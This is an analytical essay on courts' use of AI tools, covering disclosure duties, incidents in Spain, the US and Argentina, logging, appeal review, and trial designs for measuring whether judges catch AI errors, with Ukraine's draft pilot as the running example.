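Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, parties must in principle be able to see and comment on whatever anyone submits in order to influence the court. In *Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this right covered even the advice of a neutral law officer at Belgium's Court of Cassation. A supporter of disclosure can argue that parties should likewise be able to see and reply to an AI recommendation, even if the software is neutral.

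The argument is stronger in cases against a public authority. The housing authority has hundreds of similar cases, so it can gradually learn which phrases in its replies turn up in the court's rulings, while the resident has only one case. Sending both sides the note would help the resident a good deal and tell the authority little that it could not work out anyway.

Opponents of disclosure argue that a judge's preparation is secret. In *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013), a man complained that France's highest administrative court had shown a reporting judge's draft ruling to the court's independent adviser but not to him. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint because the draft was an internal working document of the judges and no party had submitted it.

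Much therefore depends on whether an AI note is more like the Belgian officer's advice or the French judge's draft. Ukraine's July draft classes the note as internal material for the judge, which treats it like the French judge's draft. But a judge of the court wrote the French draft, whereas a supplier or a ministry may shape the software that writes an AI note. Secrecy also exists so that judges can think freely and change their minds. A note generated before the judge has opened the file contains none of her thoughts, so the parties learn nothing about her deliberation from it. Her own questions to a chatbot do reveal her thinking, so there is a good case for keeping those secret.

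Courts don't usually give the parties a clerk's memorandum either. One reason is to keep the clerk candid. If he knew the parties would read the memo, he might not write that the claimant's lawyer had missed the best argument. This reason doesn't apply to software, which will produce the same note whether or not the parties see it.

The last objection is that disclosure invites needless appeals, because people who lose will blame the tool even if the judge barely looked at it. This risk is real, but a legislature can reduce it by providing that the use of a permitted tool is not in itself a ground of appeal. Early disclosure would also prevent some appeals, because a judge can correct an omission before the ruling more easily than a higher court can afterwards.

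Recommended outcomes and draft rulings are harder to disclose. A driver who receives a proposed penalty before the judge has looked at the case may take it for the verdict and give up, which was a weakness of the Ukrainian ministry's "likely outcome" message. If the court withholds the draft until after the ruling, he cannot respond to the most influential output. The working order from the previous section, in which the judge decides first and the tool only puts her decision into words, avoids most of this problem. The draft then contains no outside advice on the result, and the court can disclose the tool's use together with the ruling. For keyword searches, a general statement on the court's website is enough.

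### Notice in Ukraine and California

Under paragraph 15 of the July draft, *On the Implementation of an Experimental Project*, a driver "may be informed" through the government's Diia portal that the court has registered his case and that he can send explanations and evidence electronically. To receive this optional notification there, he must have installed the Diia app and confirmed his identity in it. Under paragraph 16, the notification does not replace the ordinary summons, so a driver without the app still gets a hearing, but he may never learn about the AI.

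Paragraph 17 lists what the notification may contain. Most items are ordinary rights, such as inspecting the case materials, getting legal help, attending the hearing, asking for a postponement and appealing. Another item is the "possible use" of AI as an auxiliary tool that does not establish guilt, set a penalty or predict the outcome. A driver who reads this learns roughly what kind of output the judge may get, but not whether a note exists in his case, since files that the software cannot process go to the judge without one.

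The draft does not entitle the driver to a copy of the software's note to the judge. He may inspect the case materials, but the note probably isn't among them, because it counts as neither evidence nor a procedural document. The draft also doesn't require the ruling to mention the note. Even a driver who uses the app and reads every message could therefore go through the whole case without finding out what information the software gave the judge about him.

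California's rules are weaker still. According to CalMatters, a news organisation that obtained the courts' AI policies, the superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties require disclosure only if generative AI wrote the entire document. A judge who changes one sentence of a draft does not have to disclose anything. Since judges in the Los Angeles pilot must review and edit every draft, they would rarely have to disclose that they used AI.

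Both courts are testing Learned Hand's drafting and research tool, and both refused to tell CalMatters whether claimants know their cases are being used. The Los Angeles court said that it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided. If it does only that, the people in those cases lose little by not knowing, but the court's contract also allows tests on live cases. The company says it checks the tool for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported, so a claimant who learned of the tests would have had little evidence for judging the tool.

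The US federal courts let the people who use AI tools decide whether to disclose that use. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate that interim guidance from July 2025 recommends considering whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom. A judge can therefore follow the guidance by considering disclosure and deciding against it. In Portugal, by contrast, ECO reported that judges must disclose the use of AI in their decisions.

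Ukraine could improve its version by having the court send the software's note to the driver through the same channel, or by post if he doesn't use the app, and give him a few days to reply. The note contains no view on guilt or penalty, so he could not mistake it for a verdict.

### How judges' use of chatbots came to light

None of the best-known cases came to light because a court disclosed its use of AI. In Spain, a magistrate on a provincial court had to write the judgment in a civil appeal that his panel had already discussed. He uploaded the case file to ChatGPT without telling his colleagues, then gave them a text to sign that still contained some of his exchanges with the program. According to El Español's *El primer expediente a un juez por usar IA en una sentencia* (2026), ChatGPT had mentioned a refusal to admit evidence, and he had asked which evidence and where that came from,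 as well as requesting a slightly longer text. His colleagues reported him to the president of the court, who informed the General Council of the Judiciary.

The official in charge of disciplinary cases proposed suspending the judge for 15 days for "inexcusable ignorance" of his duties, and also fining him. On 27 April 2026, the council's disciplinary commission imposed only a €1,000 fine for revealing case information, according to El País' *El Poder Judicial sanciona a un juez por usar Chat GPT* (2026). It rejected the more serious charge by six votes to one. The majority did not consider it proven that ChatGPT had written the judgment, and took into account that the panel had already deliberated on the reasons and the outcome. The public prosecutors had wanted no sanction.

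He was therefore penalized for sending the file to an outside service, not for his reasoning. His colleagues also knew the panel's decision before the text was written. A judge who decides a housing allowance case alone has no colleagues to confirm that her decision came before the text, or to notice a question left in it before she signs.

In the two American cases, nobody in the judges' chambers caught the errors before the orders went out. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. In New Jersey, an intern of Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for research in a securities lawsuit. In Mississippi, a clerk of Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant",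 according to the judge's letter, which Fox News quotes. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges said the orders had not gone through their usual review.

After lawyers noticed the errors, the judges withdrew the orders. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, they first described the mistakes as clerical. They gave the full explanation only after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them in October 2025, and most litigants cannot count on a senator to find out why a ruling went wrong. Neals, who had banned AI from legal research and drafting only verbally, now has a written ban. Wingate requires cited cases to be printed out for checking.

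In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a chatbot's sentence introducing the section on the defence's objections to the evidence as "re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The defence did not raise this in its appeal, which concerned camera footage, an expert report and the punishment. The judges of the local criminal appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, found the line themselves while reading the judgment. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), decided on 15 October, they annulled the conviction and called for a new trial. Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that without that line they would never have discovered the use of AI.

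On 13 March 2026, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the province's highest court, revoked the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* and ordered a new panel to decide the defence's original complaints. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the highest court was also examining the trial judge's conduct, but the outcome is not known. Nine months after the conviction, no appeal court had yet ruled on what the footage and the expert report proved. The case is a good example of the needless litigation over AI that some people fear, although the appeal judges, not the defendant, raised the issue.

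In each country, someone carelessly left a trace. Probably nobody would have found out if the Spanish magistrate and the Argentine judge had deleted a few lines and the American staff had checked their quotations.

### What a log should record

With a log, discovering that the tool was used depends less on someone's carelessness. Under paragraph 5 of the July draft, the court system may record the date, time, data sources, tool version and result of the processing, and the fact that a user opened the result. These entries are a good start, and the table compares them with what someone would need to reconstruct the housing case.

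| Entry | Example from the housing case | In paragraph 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Note finished on 3 May at 09:14 | Yes |
| Sources | 38 of the 40 pages, and the register of judgments as it stood on 2 May | Yes, but not clearly the pages that the tool failed to use |
| Version | The model, the search settings and the template for the note | Yes, if "version of the technical solution" includes the settings |
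| Output | The full text of the note | Unclear, since "result" could mean the text or just "completed" |
| Access | The judge opened the note on 4 May at 10:02 | Yes |
| Instructions | Any question that the judge or her staff typed | No |
| Order of work | The judge opened the file at 09:20 and entered a provisional outcome at 10:00 | No |
| Changes | The differences between the tool's draft and the signed ruling | No |

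The last omission is natural in Ukraine's case, because the tool in the July draft does not write rulings. A court that uses AI-drafted rulings should keep the original draft and use ordinary software to mark every change. A low number of changes and a high signing rate each prove little by themselves. It is much harder to explain a ruling that the judge signed four minutes after opening the draft, without opening the 40-page file.

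Even the limited Ukrainian log could reveal a serious problem, that the note was already out of date when the judge opened it. Under paragraph 18, the system automatically records the time it receives an explanation from the driver, and this can be compared with the time of the note.

The court should keep the log, including the full text of the note, at least until the time for an appeal has run out or the last appeal is over. Under paragraph 8, the courts must delete or anonymise temporary copies and derived data sets once the experiment and its report no longer require them, while the law and the technical requirements determine how long they keep the logs. If the note counts as derived data, it might be deleted before an appeal is heard, and the appeal court would find only a log entry showing that the judge opened it.

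A court's own logs do not record the use of outside AI tools. They would have recorded nothing when the Spanish magistrate and the American staff used general tools from outside the court, or in the Esquel case, where the judges could not establish which assistant their colleague had used. Spain now limits judges to approved applications, but this solves the problem only if judges comply. They are more likely to comply if the approved tool is about as good as the one on their phone.

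### Who may read the log

A detailed log can also expose judges to pressure. A court president could rank them by minutes per file, or a ministry could ask why one judge rejects twice as many drafts as a colleague. A judge who expects such scrutiny has a reason to agree with the tool, and the log would then weaken the independence it should help to prove.

Under the July draft, the digital ministry would set up a working group, with members from the ministry and the State Judicial Administration, to monitor the experiment. Paragraph 26 restricts the group to aggregated or anonymised technical data. The group may not study why a judge used or ignored a note. Under paragraph 25, police representatives may advise on data exchange but may not see case materials, notes or figures on specific cases. Paragraph 30 forbids anyone to use the findings to evaluate a judge.

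These limits protect judges well but do not help the driver. Paragraph 8 allows only authorised users, acting within their powers, to access personal data. The draft does not specify whether an appeal court is an authorised user, and it does not mention the driver's access to the log.

The parties should get the record's entries on the tool's work in their own case, including the sources, the version and the note. The times when the judge opened documents, and the instructions she typed, should stay closed unless an appeal court needs them to settle a specific complaint. A disciplinary body should be able to request them only when it already has evidence of misconduct, so that it cannot search a judge's habits for something to object to. Engineers do not need the judges' names. The ministry and the police do not need access to individual entries, particularly where the state is a party or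 the accuser.

### What an appeal court can examine

The two courts in Chubut disagreed less about AI than about whether an appeal court must be able to follow how the judge arrived at the reasons. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel thought it must, even when the reasons look adequate. The judgment didn't record that the judge had used the tool or what instruction the judge gave it, so the parties and the appeal court couldn't tell how much help the judge had asked for.

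The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut limited review to the reasons that a judge states. An appeal court may ask whether those reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent, but the deliberation behind them is secret, and the judge need not list the materials she used or discarded. The court confirmed that the province's AI guidelines bind judges, but held that a breach does not annul a ruling unless it substantively violates a constitutional guarantee or causes a party actual harm. Diario Judicial (2026) reports that a court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, applied similar logic to an appeal that a lawyer had used AI to write, finding that the use of AI alone did not invalidate it.

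An appeal court that reviews only the written reasons can easily correct a factual mistake. If the ruling calls the application late but the postmark on the envelope on page 12 proves otherwise, the court can correct this without knowing whether a person or a program made the mistake. This kind of review works badly when the judge has a choice, such as whether to excuse a delay, because a well-written ruling can pass it with either outcome. If the resident complains that the judge never made that choice, the appeal court cannot tell from the text whether this is true.

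The highest court's test also requires the person to show that the tool harmed her, but the evidence would be in records that the judge had no duty to keep. The court insisted that human control must be real and critical and come before the ruling, but it left appeal courts almost no way to check whether these conditions were met.

The Esquel appeal judges chose too drastic a remedy when they ordered a retrial of the whole case over a missing record. The trial judge may have decided the defence's objections himself and used the chatbot only to tidy up the wording. The appeal court could have examined those objections itself to find out whether his answer was right, as the defence had asked it to do.

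A workable rule would combine the two. The appeal court would examine the stated reasons in every case, but look at the process only when somebody can point to a concrete sign of trouble, such as a leftover sentence from a chatbot, an error that also appears in the tool's note, or a decision signed minutes after the file arrived. The court would then read the log and, if the judge had not made her own decision, decide the affected question afresh without deferring to her answer. Legislators would have to write such a rule, and few seem to have started. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a Spanish legal forum from November 2026, starts from the lack of a clear procedural framework.

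### Why few errors in small cases reach an appeal court

An appeal court can correct only the rulings that are appealed. Suppose judges using an AI tool make 10,000 rulings on benefits, and 300 of them wrongly go against the applicant. If one in ten of those 300 applicants appeals and the appeal court recognises two thirds of the errors it reviews, it corrects 20 rulings and 280 stand. A court that recognised every error would correct only ten more. If twice as many of those applicants appealed, the court would correct 20 more, even if it still recognised only two thirds of the errors.

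People have good reasons not to appeal. The fee, the forms and a day off work may be a greater burden than the fine, and a resident behind on her rent may need to look for cheaper housing before she looks for a lawyer. Most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond to the claim, so they are unlikely to contest the judgment. An applicant whose ruling doesn't mention the hospital letter may assume the judge read it and found it irrelevant.

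Sometimes the law also rules out an appeal. Diario Judicial (2026) reports that an Argentine civil appeal court refused to hear a lawyer's appeal over a fee of 300,000 pesos because the new minimum was 3.2 million. Such a minimum saves the higher court time, but, like Ukraine's limits on appeals in cases of minor complexity, it would leave fewer chances to catch the tool's mistakes in cases with AI drafts.

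The July draft at least makes appealing a little easier. Under paragraph 23, any message about the ruling that a driver receives through Diia must explain his right to appeal, the time limit and the procedure. He can also pay his fine in the app. Payment does not normally end his right to appeal, but many people will pay and consider the matter finished.

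## Testing whether human control works

Appeals reveal so few errors that a court has to find out for itself whether its judges correct the tool's recommendations or merely sign them. The disagreement rate, the share of cases in which a judge rejects the tool's recommendation, is the easiest figure to collect, but a court can learn almost nothing from it alone.

### Why 2% disagreement can mean almost anything

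Suppose judges reject a tool's proposal in 20 of 1,000 cases, or 2%. Three very different courts would report that figure.

| In 1,000 cases | Court A | Court B | Court C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals by the tool | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals that judges reject | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct proposals that judges reject | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Disagreement rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong rulings | 0 | 80 | 40 |

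Judges in Court A catch every error. In Court B they catch only a fifth, and in Court C they reject nothing but correct proposals. In general,

disagreement rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w,

where e is the tool's error rate, c the catch rate and w the share of correct proposals that judges reject. A court that knows only the disagreement rate has one equation with three unknowns.

Frequent agreement doesn't prove that judges follow the tool either. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the randomised American bail trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed. In Dane County, Wisconsin, software recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge had seen it and 69.9% of cases where the judge had not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement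 by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

The effect was larger when the software recommended the harsher option, cash bail. In those cases, the judge imposed cash bail 43% of the time when not shown the recommendation and 52% of the time when shown it.

### Choosing at random which cases get the tool

A court can copy the Wisconsin design in five steps.

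1. The software prepares its output for every eligible case and stores it.
2. A random draw determines whether the judge sees the output. Neither the judge nor the supplier can influence the draw.
3. The judge has the same amount of time for each case in both groups.
4. Reviewers who don't know the result of the draw check a random sample of rulings from both groups.
5. The court compares the groups as the draw created them, even if some judges ignored the tool. Otherwise it would be comparing keen users with everyone else.

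The design works even where the law requires a human decision, because a judge decides every case. It also lets researchers estimate how well the tool would have decided cases alone. In Wisconsin, both the recommendation formula and a language model would have made worse bail decisions than the judge, though this may not hold for newer models.

If each judge handles some cases with the tool's notes and some without, she may learn the posting rule from a note in one case and apply it in a later case that has no note. This would hide part of the tool's benefit. The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT avoided most of this problem by assigning judges, rather than cases, to the groups, but such a trial needs many more judges because judges differ from one another.

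In Ukraine's July draft, the judge may ignore any note and the procedure is the same without one, so drivers in a randomly chosen group without notes would lose no procedural right. Some people will object to a lottery among litigants, but nobody can tell which group is worse off until it is known whether the tool helps.

Disclosure complicates the comparison because Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a recommendation can affect what happens only through the judge's decision. If the court sends the resident her note, she may reply that her sister posted the form on 13 March, and her reply may change the ruling. The trial then measures the combined effect of the note and the reply, which is still worth knowing.

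The main difficulty is the number of cases required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong rulings from 3% to 2%, a court needs about 3,800 cases in each of two groups. It must also establish the correct ruling in every case, which would take about 7,600 hours at an hour per case.

### Having a second judge decide again

In bail cases, later events partly show whether a decision was right, because a released person either returns to court or doesn't. No later event will show whether the resident's application was on time, so someone has to work that out from the file.

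The court draws closed cases at random and removes the tool's output, the first ruling and the first judge's name. A second judge decides from the complete file, with enough time to read it. If the two results differ, a third judge decides which is right without knowing which judge used the tool. Finally, someone compares the agreed answer with the tool's original proposal.

This would distinguish the three courts. Each signed 980 proposals. If second judges review 300 of these from each court, they should find no errors in Court A, about 24 in Court B and about six in Court C. They also need to review the 20 rejections, or nobody will learn that judges in Court C were rejecting correct proposals.

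Careful judges sometimes disagree even without a tool, so the court needs second decisions on unassisted cases too. If judges differ in 4% of those, a 4% difference in the assisted cases is not unusual. The review should also happen while people can still appeal. Otherwise the court may discover that it wrongly refused someone an allowance when it is too late for that person to appeal.

Finding no errors in 300 random cases shows only that the true error rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence (if the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%). The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 10% for 30 cases without errors and 0.1% for 3,000. Ukraine has 900,000 offence cases a year, so an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 9,000 wrong rulings a year.

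Estimates of the catch rate are even less certain, because they are based only on the cases where the tool errs. If a tool errs in 5% of cases, 300 cases contain about 15 errors. Even if judges caught all 15, the court could conclude only that they catch more than about 82%.

### Planting errors in test files

The tool's natural errors accumulate slowly, so a court can test its judges with errors it creates. It takes closed files, removes the names and prepares two versions of the tool's output for each, one correct and one with a known flaw, such as the missing envelope, a repealed deadline or a judgment cited for the opposite of what it decided. Half the judges get the correct version and half get the flawed one, and all work with their usual software and in their usual time. The court counts the flaws they catch and the correct statements they wrongly change.

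Courts should plant errors in AI recommendations only in simulations. In a live case, an error that the judge misses could lead to a wrong ruling against a real person. The court could correct missed errors before the ruling goes out, but someone would then have to interfere in a judge's pending case.

Judges probably read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Test files also contain more errors than real ones. If the tool errs in 2% of real cases, a test with two flaws in 20 files has five times the normal error rate. The measured catch rate is therefore likely to be too high. A judge who catches an error in a test may still miss a similar one at work, though a judge who misses it even in a test is unlikely to catch it on a busy afternoon.

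Testing fifty judges on two flaws each gives 100 observations. If they catch 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and the range is wider if judges differ a lot. This wouldn't prove that they exceed the 59% break-even rate from the earlier example. The average can also hide large differences, since half the judges might catch 90% of flaws and the other half 30%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found substantial gaps in research on how judges differ in their responses to AI advice, so a test should also report how much catch rates vary between judges.

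### Reading times and results for different claimants

Reading times are easy to collect because a log can record them in every case. A judge who signs a decision 90 seconds after first opening a 40-page file can't have read it, unless she used a printout. Long times prove little, since the log looks the same whether she is reading or away from her desk.

Comparing reading times between the random groups is more useful. If judges spend 38 minutes on a file without the tool and 9 with it, the tool is replacing much of their reading, and planted errors can show what they miss as a result. But once a court sets a minimum reading time, some judges will leave the file open until the time has passed. Reading time is best reported for the whole court, with no consequences for individual judges.

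The court should also compare outcomes between groups of claimants, for example those with and without lawyers or those who submit typed and handwritten claims. This information is in the files, so the court doesn't need to ask anyone about their health or origin. Suppose that, without the tool, claimants with lawyers win 40% of cases and those without lawyers win 30%. Weaker cases may explain this gap of ten percentage points. If the gap is 18 points in the cases randomly chosen for the tool, weaker cases are unlikely to explain the extra eight.

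*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial, includes a method for testing whether recommendations make the judge's decisions fairer. This differs from testing the algorithm for bias, because the algorithm's bias interacts with the judge's. For example, a judge might correct a harsh proposal when the claimant writes well but leave it unchanged when the claimant doesn't.

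Such comparisons need many cases. With 500 claimants in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the eight-point change is also about eight points. Small courts would have to pool their results.

### What studies in Brazil and Ecuador measured

Studies of AI in working courts often measure speed, which is much easier to measure than correctness. *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) evaluates the use of MIDAS in Fortaleza, in the Brazilian state of Ceará. MIDAS is a program that groups rulings with similar wording. After each ruling, clerks prepare the documents needed to carry it out, such as a summons letter or a notice to the parties. The study calls each of these documents a "case file". With MIDAS, a clerk can analyse ten nearly identical orders once and produce ten letters in a batch, changing only details such as names.

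The pilot ran from 30 June to 14 August 2025 with 62 clerks, of whom 37 used MIDAS and 25 did not. MIDAS users produced about ten more documents per day than the control group, or 37% more. This estimate is imprecise, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 19 documents per day.

A script randomly selected some of the grouped rulings for the control group, but nobody assigned the clerks at random. Faster clerks may have ended up with MIDAS, and the statistical model can't rule this out. Urgent work made up 44% of the control group's documents and only 2% of the MIDAS group's, though adjusting for this barely changed the result. Pierri and colleagues call the gain a lower bound because 22 of the MIDAS users did part of their work the old way, but this argument is convincing only if the two groups were equally fast to begin with.

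Pierri and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot didn't measure whether the documents were correct. It also didn't test judges' control, since MIDAS is used after the judge has ruled. Their argument that a wrong grouping may waste time but can't directly affect the parties' rights is a little too optimistic. A summons starts the defendant's deadlines, and a clerk who misreads a batch could repeat the mistake in ten letters.

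*Evaluating AI decision tools in Ecuador's courts* (Rodríguez-Salcedo, Martínez-Bonilla and colleagues, 2025, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*) deals more directly with judges' decisions, but its evidence is weaker. It compared 25 cases from before the introduction of AI with 25 from afterwards, chosen deliberately and matched by jurisdiction and type of procedure. The average duration fell from 72.4 to 48.9 days. Agreement between evaluators rose from 0.65 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

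The study had no control group, so new staff, simpler cases or another reform could explain the shorter duration. The agreement figures come from only five pairs of cases, and the article doesn't name the AI tool. The published averages and standard deviations also imply a t-value of about 6.9 and a confidence interval of roughly 17 to 30 days, but the article reports 5.24 and 18.6 to 28.4 days. The difference in duration is statistically significant either way, but the mismatch is a reason for caution.

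Rodríguez-Salcedo and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, but conclude that AI can improve judicial decisions without displacing human deliberation, even though they did not observe that deliberation. Higher agreement could mean that judges understood the law better or that they followed the same tool, including when its drafts were wrong. After the change, rulings contained 18.7 legal citations per 1,000 words, up from 15.3, but the study didn't test whether the citations were right. Neither the Brazilian nor the Ecuadorian study measured how often judges caught the tool's errors.

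### What the Ukrainian monitors may examine

Under paragraphs 24–30 of the July draft, *On the Implementation of an Experimental Project*, a working group would monitor Ukraine's pilot and meet at least once a month. It could measure how accurately the software reads text, how completely it structures the data, how many technical errors it makes, and how stable and secure it is. It could also use aggregated data from judges' voluntary ratings of the notes, and examine a random sample of anonymised results more closely. The digital ministry would publish a final report on its website.

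The group may not assess whether rulings were lawful or well founded, or analyse why a judge used or ignored a note. Like the limits on who may read the logs, these rules protect judicial independence, because a judge who had to explain to the ministry why she ignored its note would feel safer using it.

The ministry's draft procedure shows that this concern is realistic. Its monitoring council would include a police representative and send its decisions to the police. At least eight members would be judges, a narrow majority if everyone attended, but the deputy minister chairing the council would break ties. The council could examine AI-written drafts and anonymised case materials, so it might well discover bad drafts. But it would also have the task of avoiding "groundless" rejections.

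The July draft removes that pressure by keeping the monitors away from judges' decisions, so the pilot can't show whether human control works. Suppose the software reads every page of a drink-driving file correctly and never crashes, but the note leaves out the driver's explanation. The judge doesn't notice, finds the note convenient and gives it the highest rating, and the driver loses his licence. Every permitted measure could still look excellent, unless the technical requirements treat the omission as incomplete data.

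Voluntary ratings also leave out the judges who don't respond. If 60 of 200 judges respond and 54 of them are satisfied, the report can correctly give a satisfaction rate of 90%, although 140 judges gave no opinion. The pilot has no proper comparison group either. Files that the software can't process go to the judge without a note, but many of them may be handwritten or incomplete, so they may differ from the rest in more than the missing note.

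These gaps matter because the stated purpose is to test whether the notes are accurate and useful, as well as technically feasible. In 2026, CEPEJ criticised developers of judicial AI for often pursuing technology for its own sake instead of solving a clearly defined problem. A report limited to technical measures would make that mistake hard to detect.

The draft may allow a better test of the tool itself, because it bars the group from accessing non-anonymised files but does not expressly bar it from accessing anonymised ones. A reviewer could compare the anonymised files with the notes and count missing explanations and misdescribed judgments, without looking at any ruling. This would show how often the tool makes errors, but not how often judges catch them.

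### Testing judges without exposing them

A separate study could measure the catch rate without giving the ministry information about individual judges. The Council of Judges, a body of the judiciary, could commission a university to run simulations. Volunteer judges would decide closed, anonymised cases, some with notes and some without. Some of the notes would contain planted flaws. The researchers would store the results under code numbers, destroy the list linking those numbers to names and publish only figures for large groups.

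The July draft permits analysis of anonymised offence data from 2022 to 2024, but only to check the tool's accuracy, stability and safety. The government would have to add permission to use the data for simulations. Paragraph 30 forbids using the monitors' findings to evaluate a judge, and the government should also extend this ban to the university's results.

Volunteers may be more interested in AI than their colleagues, and perhaps more careful with it. Deciding a random sample of real cases a second time would avoid this problem, but it is more sensitive because it tests whether judges decided correctly. The judiciary would have to organise this itself, and judges may fear headlines about an 8% error rate. Including cases decided without notes would at least show whether the tool contributed to the errors.

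### When to suspend a tool or widen its use

Under paragraph 12 of the July draft, a suspension for technical faults or for security and data breaches lasts until someone fixes the problem, and judges continue their cases without notes. This rule is sensible for breakdowns, but it has no numerical threshold and doesn't cover a failure of human control, such as judges no longer opening the files.

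A court should set its own limits before the first case, because people who have invested in a tool can find reasons to tolerate almost any result. The table lists some suggested limits.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| In a random sample, more than 1% of notes misstate a decisive date or omit the person's explanation | Suspend the tool until a corrected version produces 300 randomly chosen notes without such an error |
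| In simulations, judges make more errors with the tool than without it | Withdraw recommendations and drafts, and test simpler outputs separately |
| Judges sign more than 1% of rulings without opening the file | Reduce the number of cases per day, and suspend the tool if this doesn't help |
| The tool clearly widens the gap between claimants with and without lawyers | Suspend it in the affected category |

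Widening a tool's use requires stronger evidence. The court should decide in advance how large an increase in wrong rulings it could accept, and widen the tool's use only if a trial rules out a larger one. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a trial with 200 cases will rarely detect a difference even if one exists. If judges normally err in 3% of cases and the limit is an increase of one percentage point, the trial needs about 3,600 cases in each group. A national pilot could reach that number, but most single courts could not.

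Each extension to a new type of case or output also needs its own test. A tool that works well in cases about late applications may fail at pension calculations, and judges may not correct its draft rulings even if tests with notes went well. From December 2027, the EU will require courts to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This assessment can identify risks, but only a trial can show whether judges catch the system's errors.

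After the MIDAS pilot, Ceará's state court decided to run a randomised trial across the state, which will also include a tool that helps judges draft decisions. Random assignment makes this far more informative than installing the software everywhere. But the pilot measured how quickly clerks prepare documents and gave no evidence on how judges handle drafts. To find out whether judges correct the drafts, the new trial would have to include second decisions on a random sample of their rulings.
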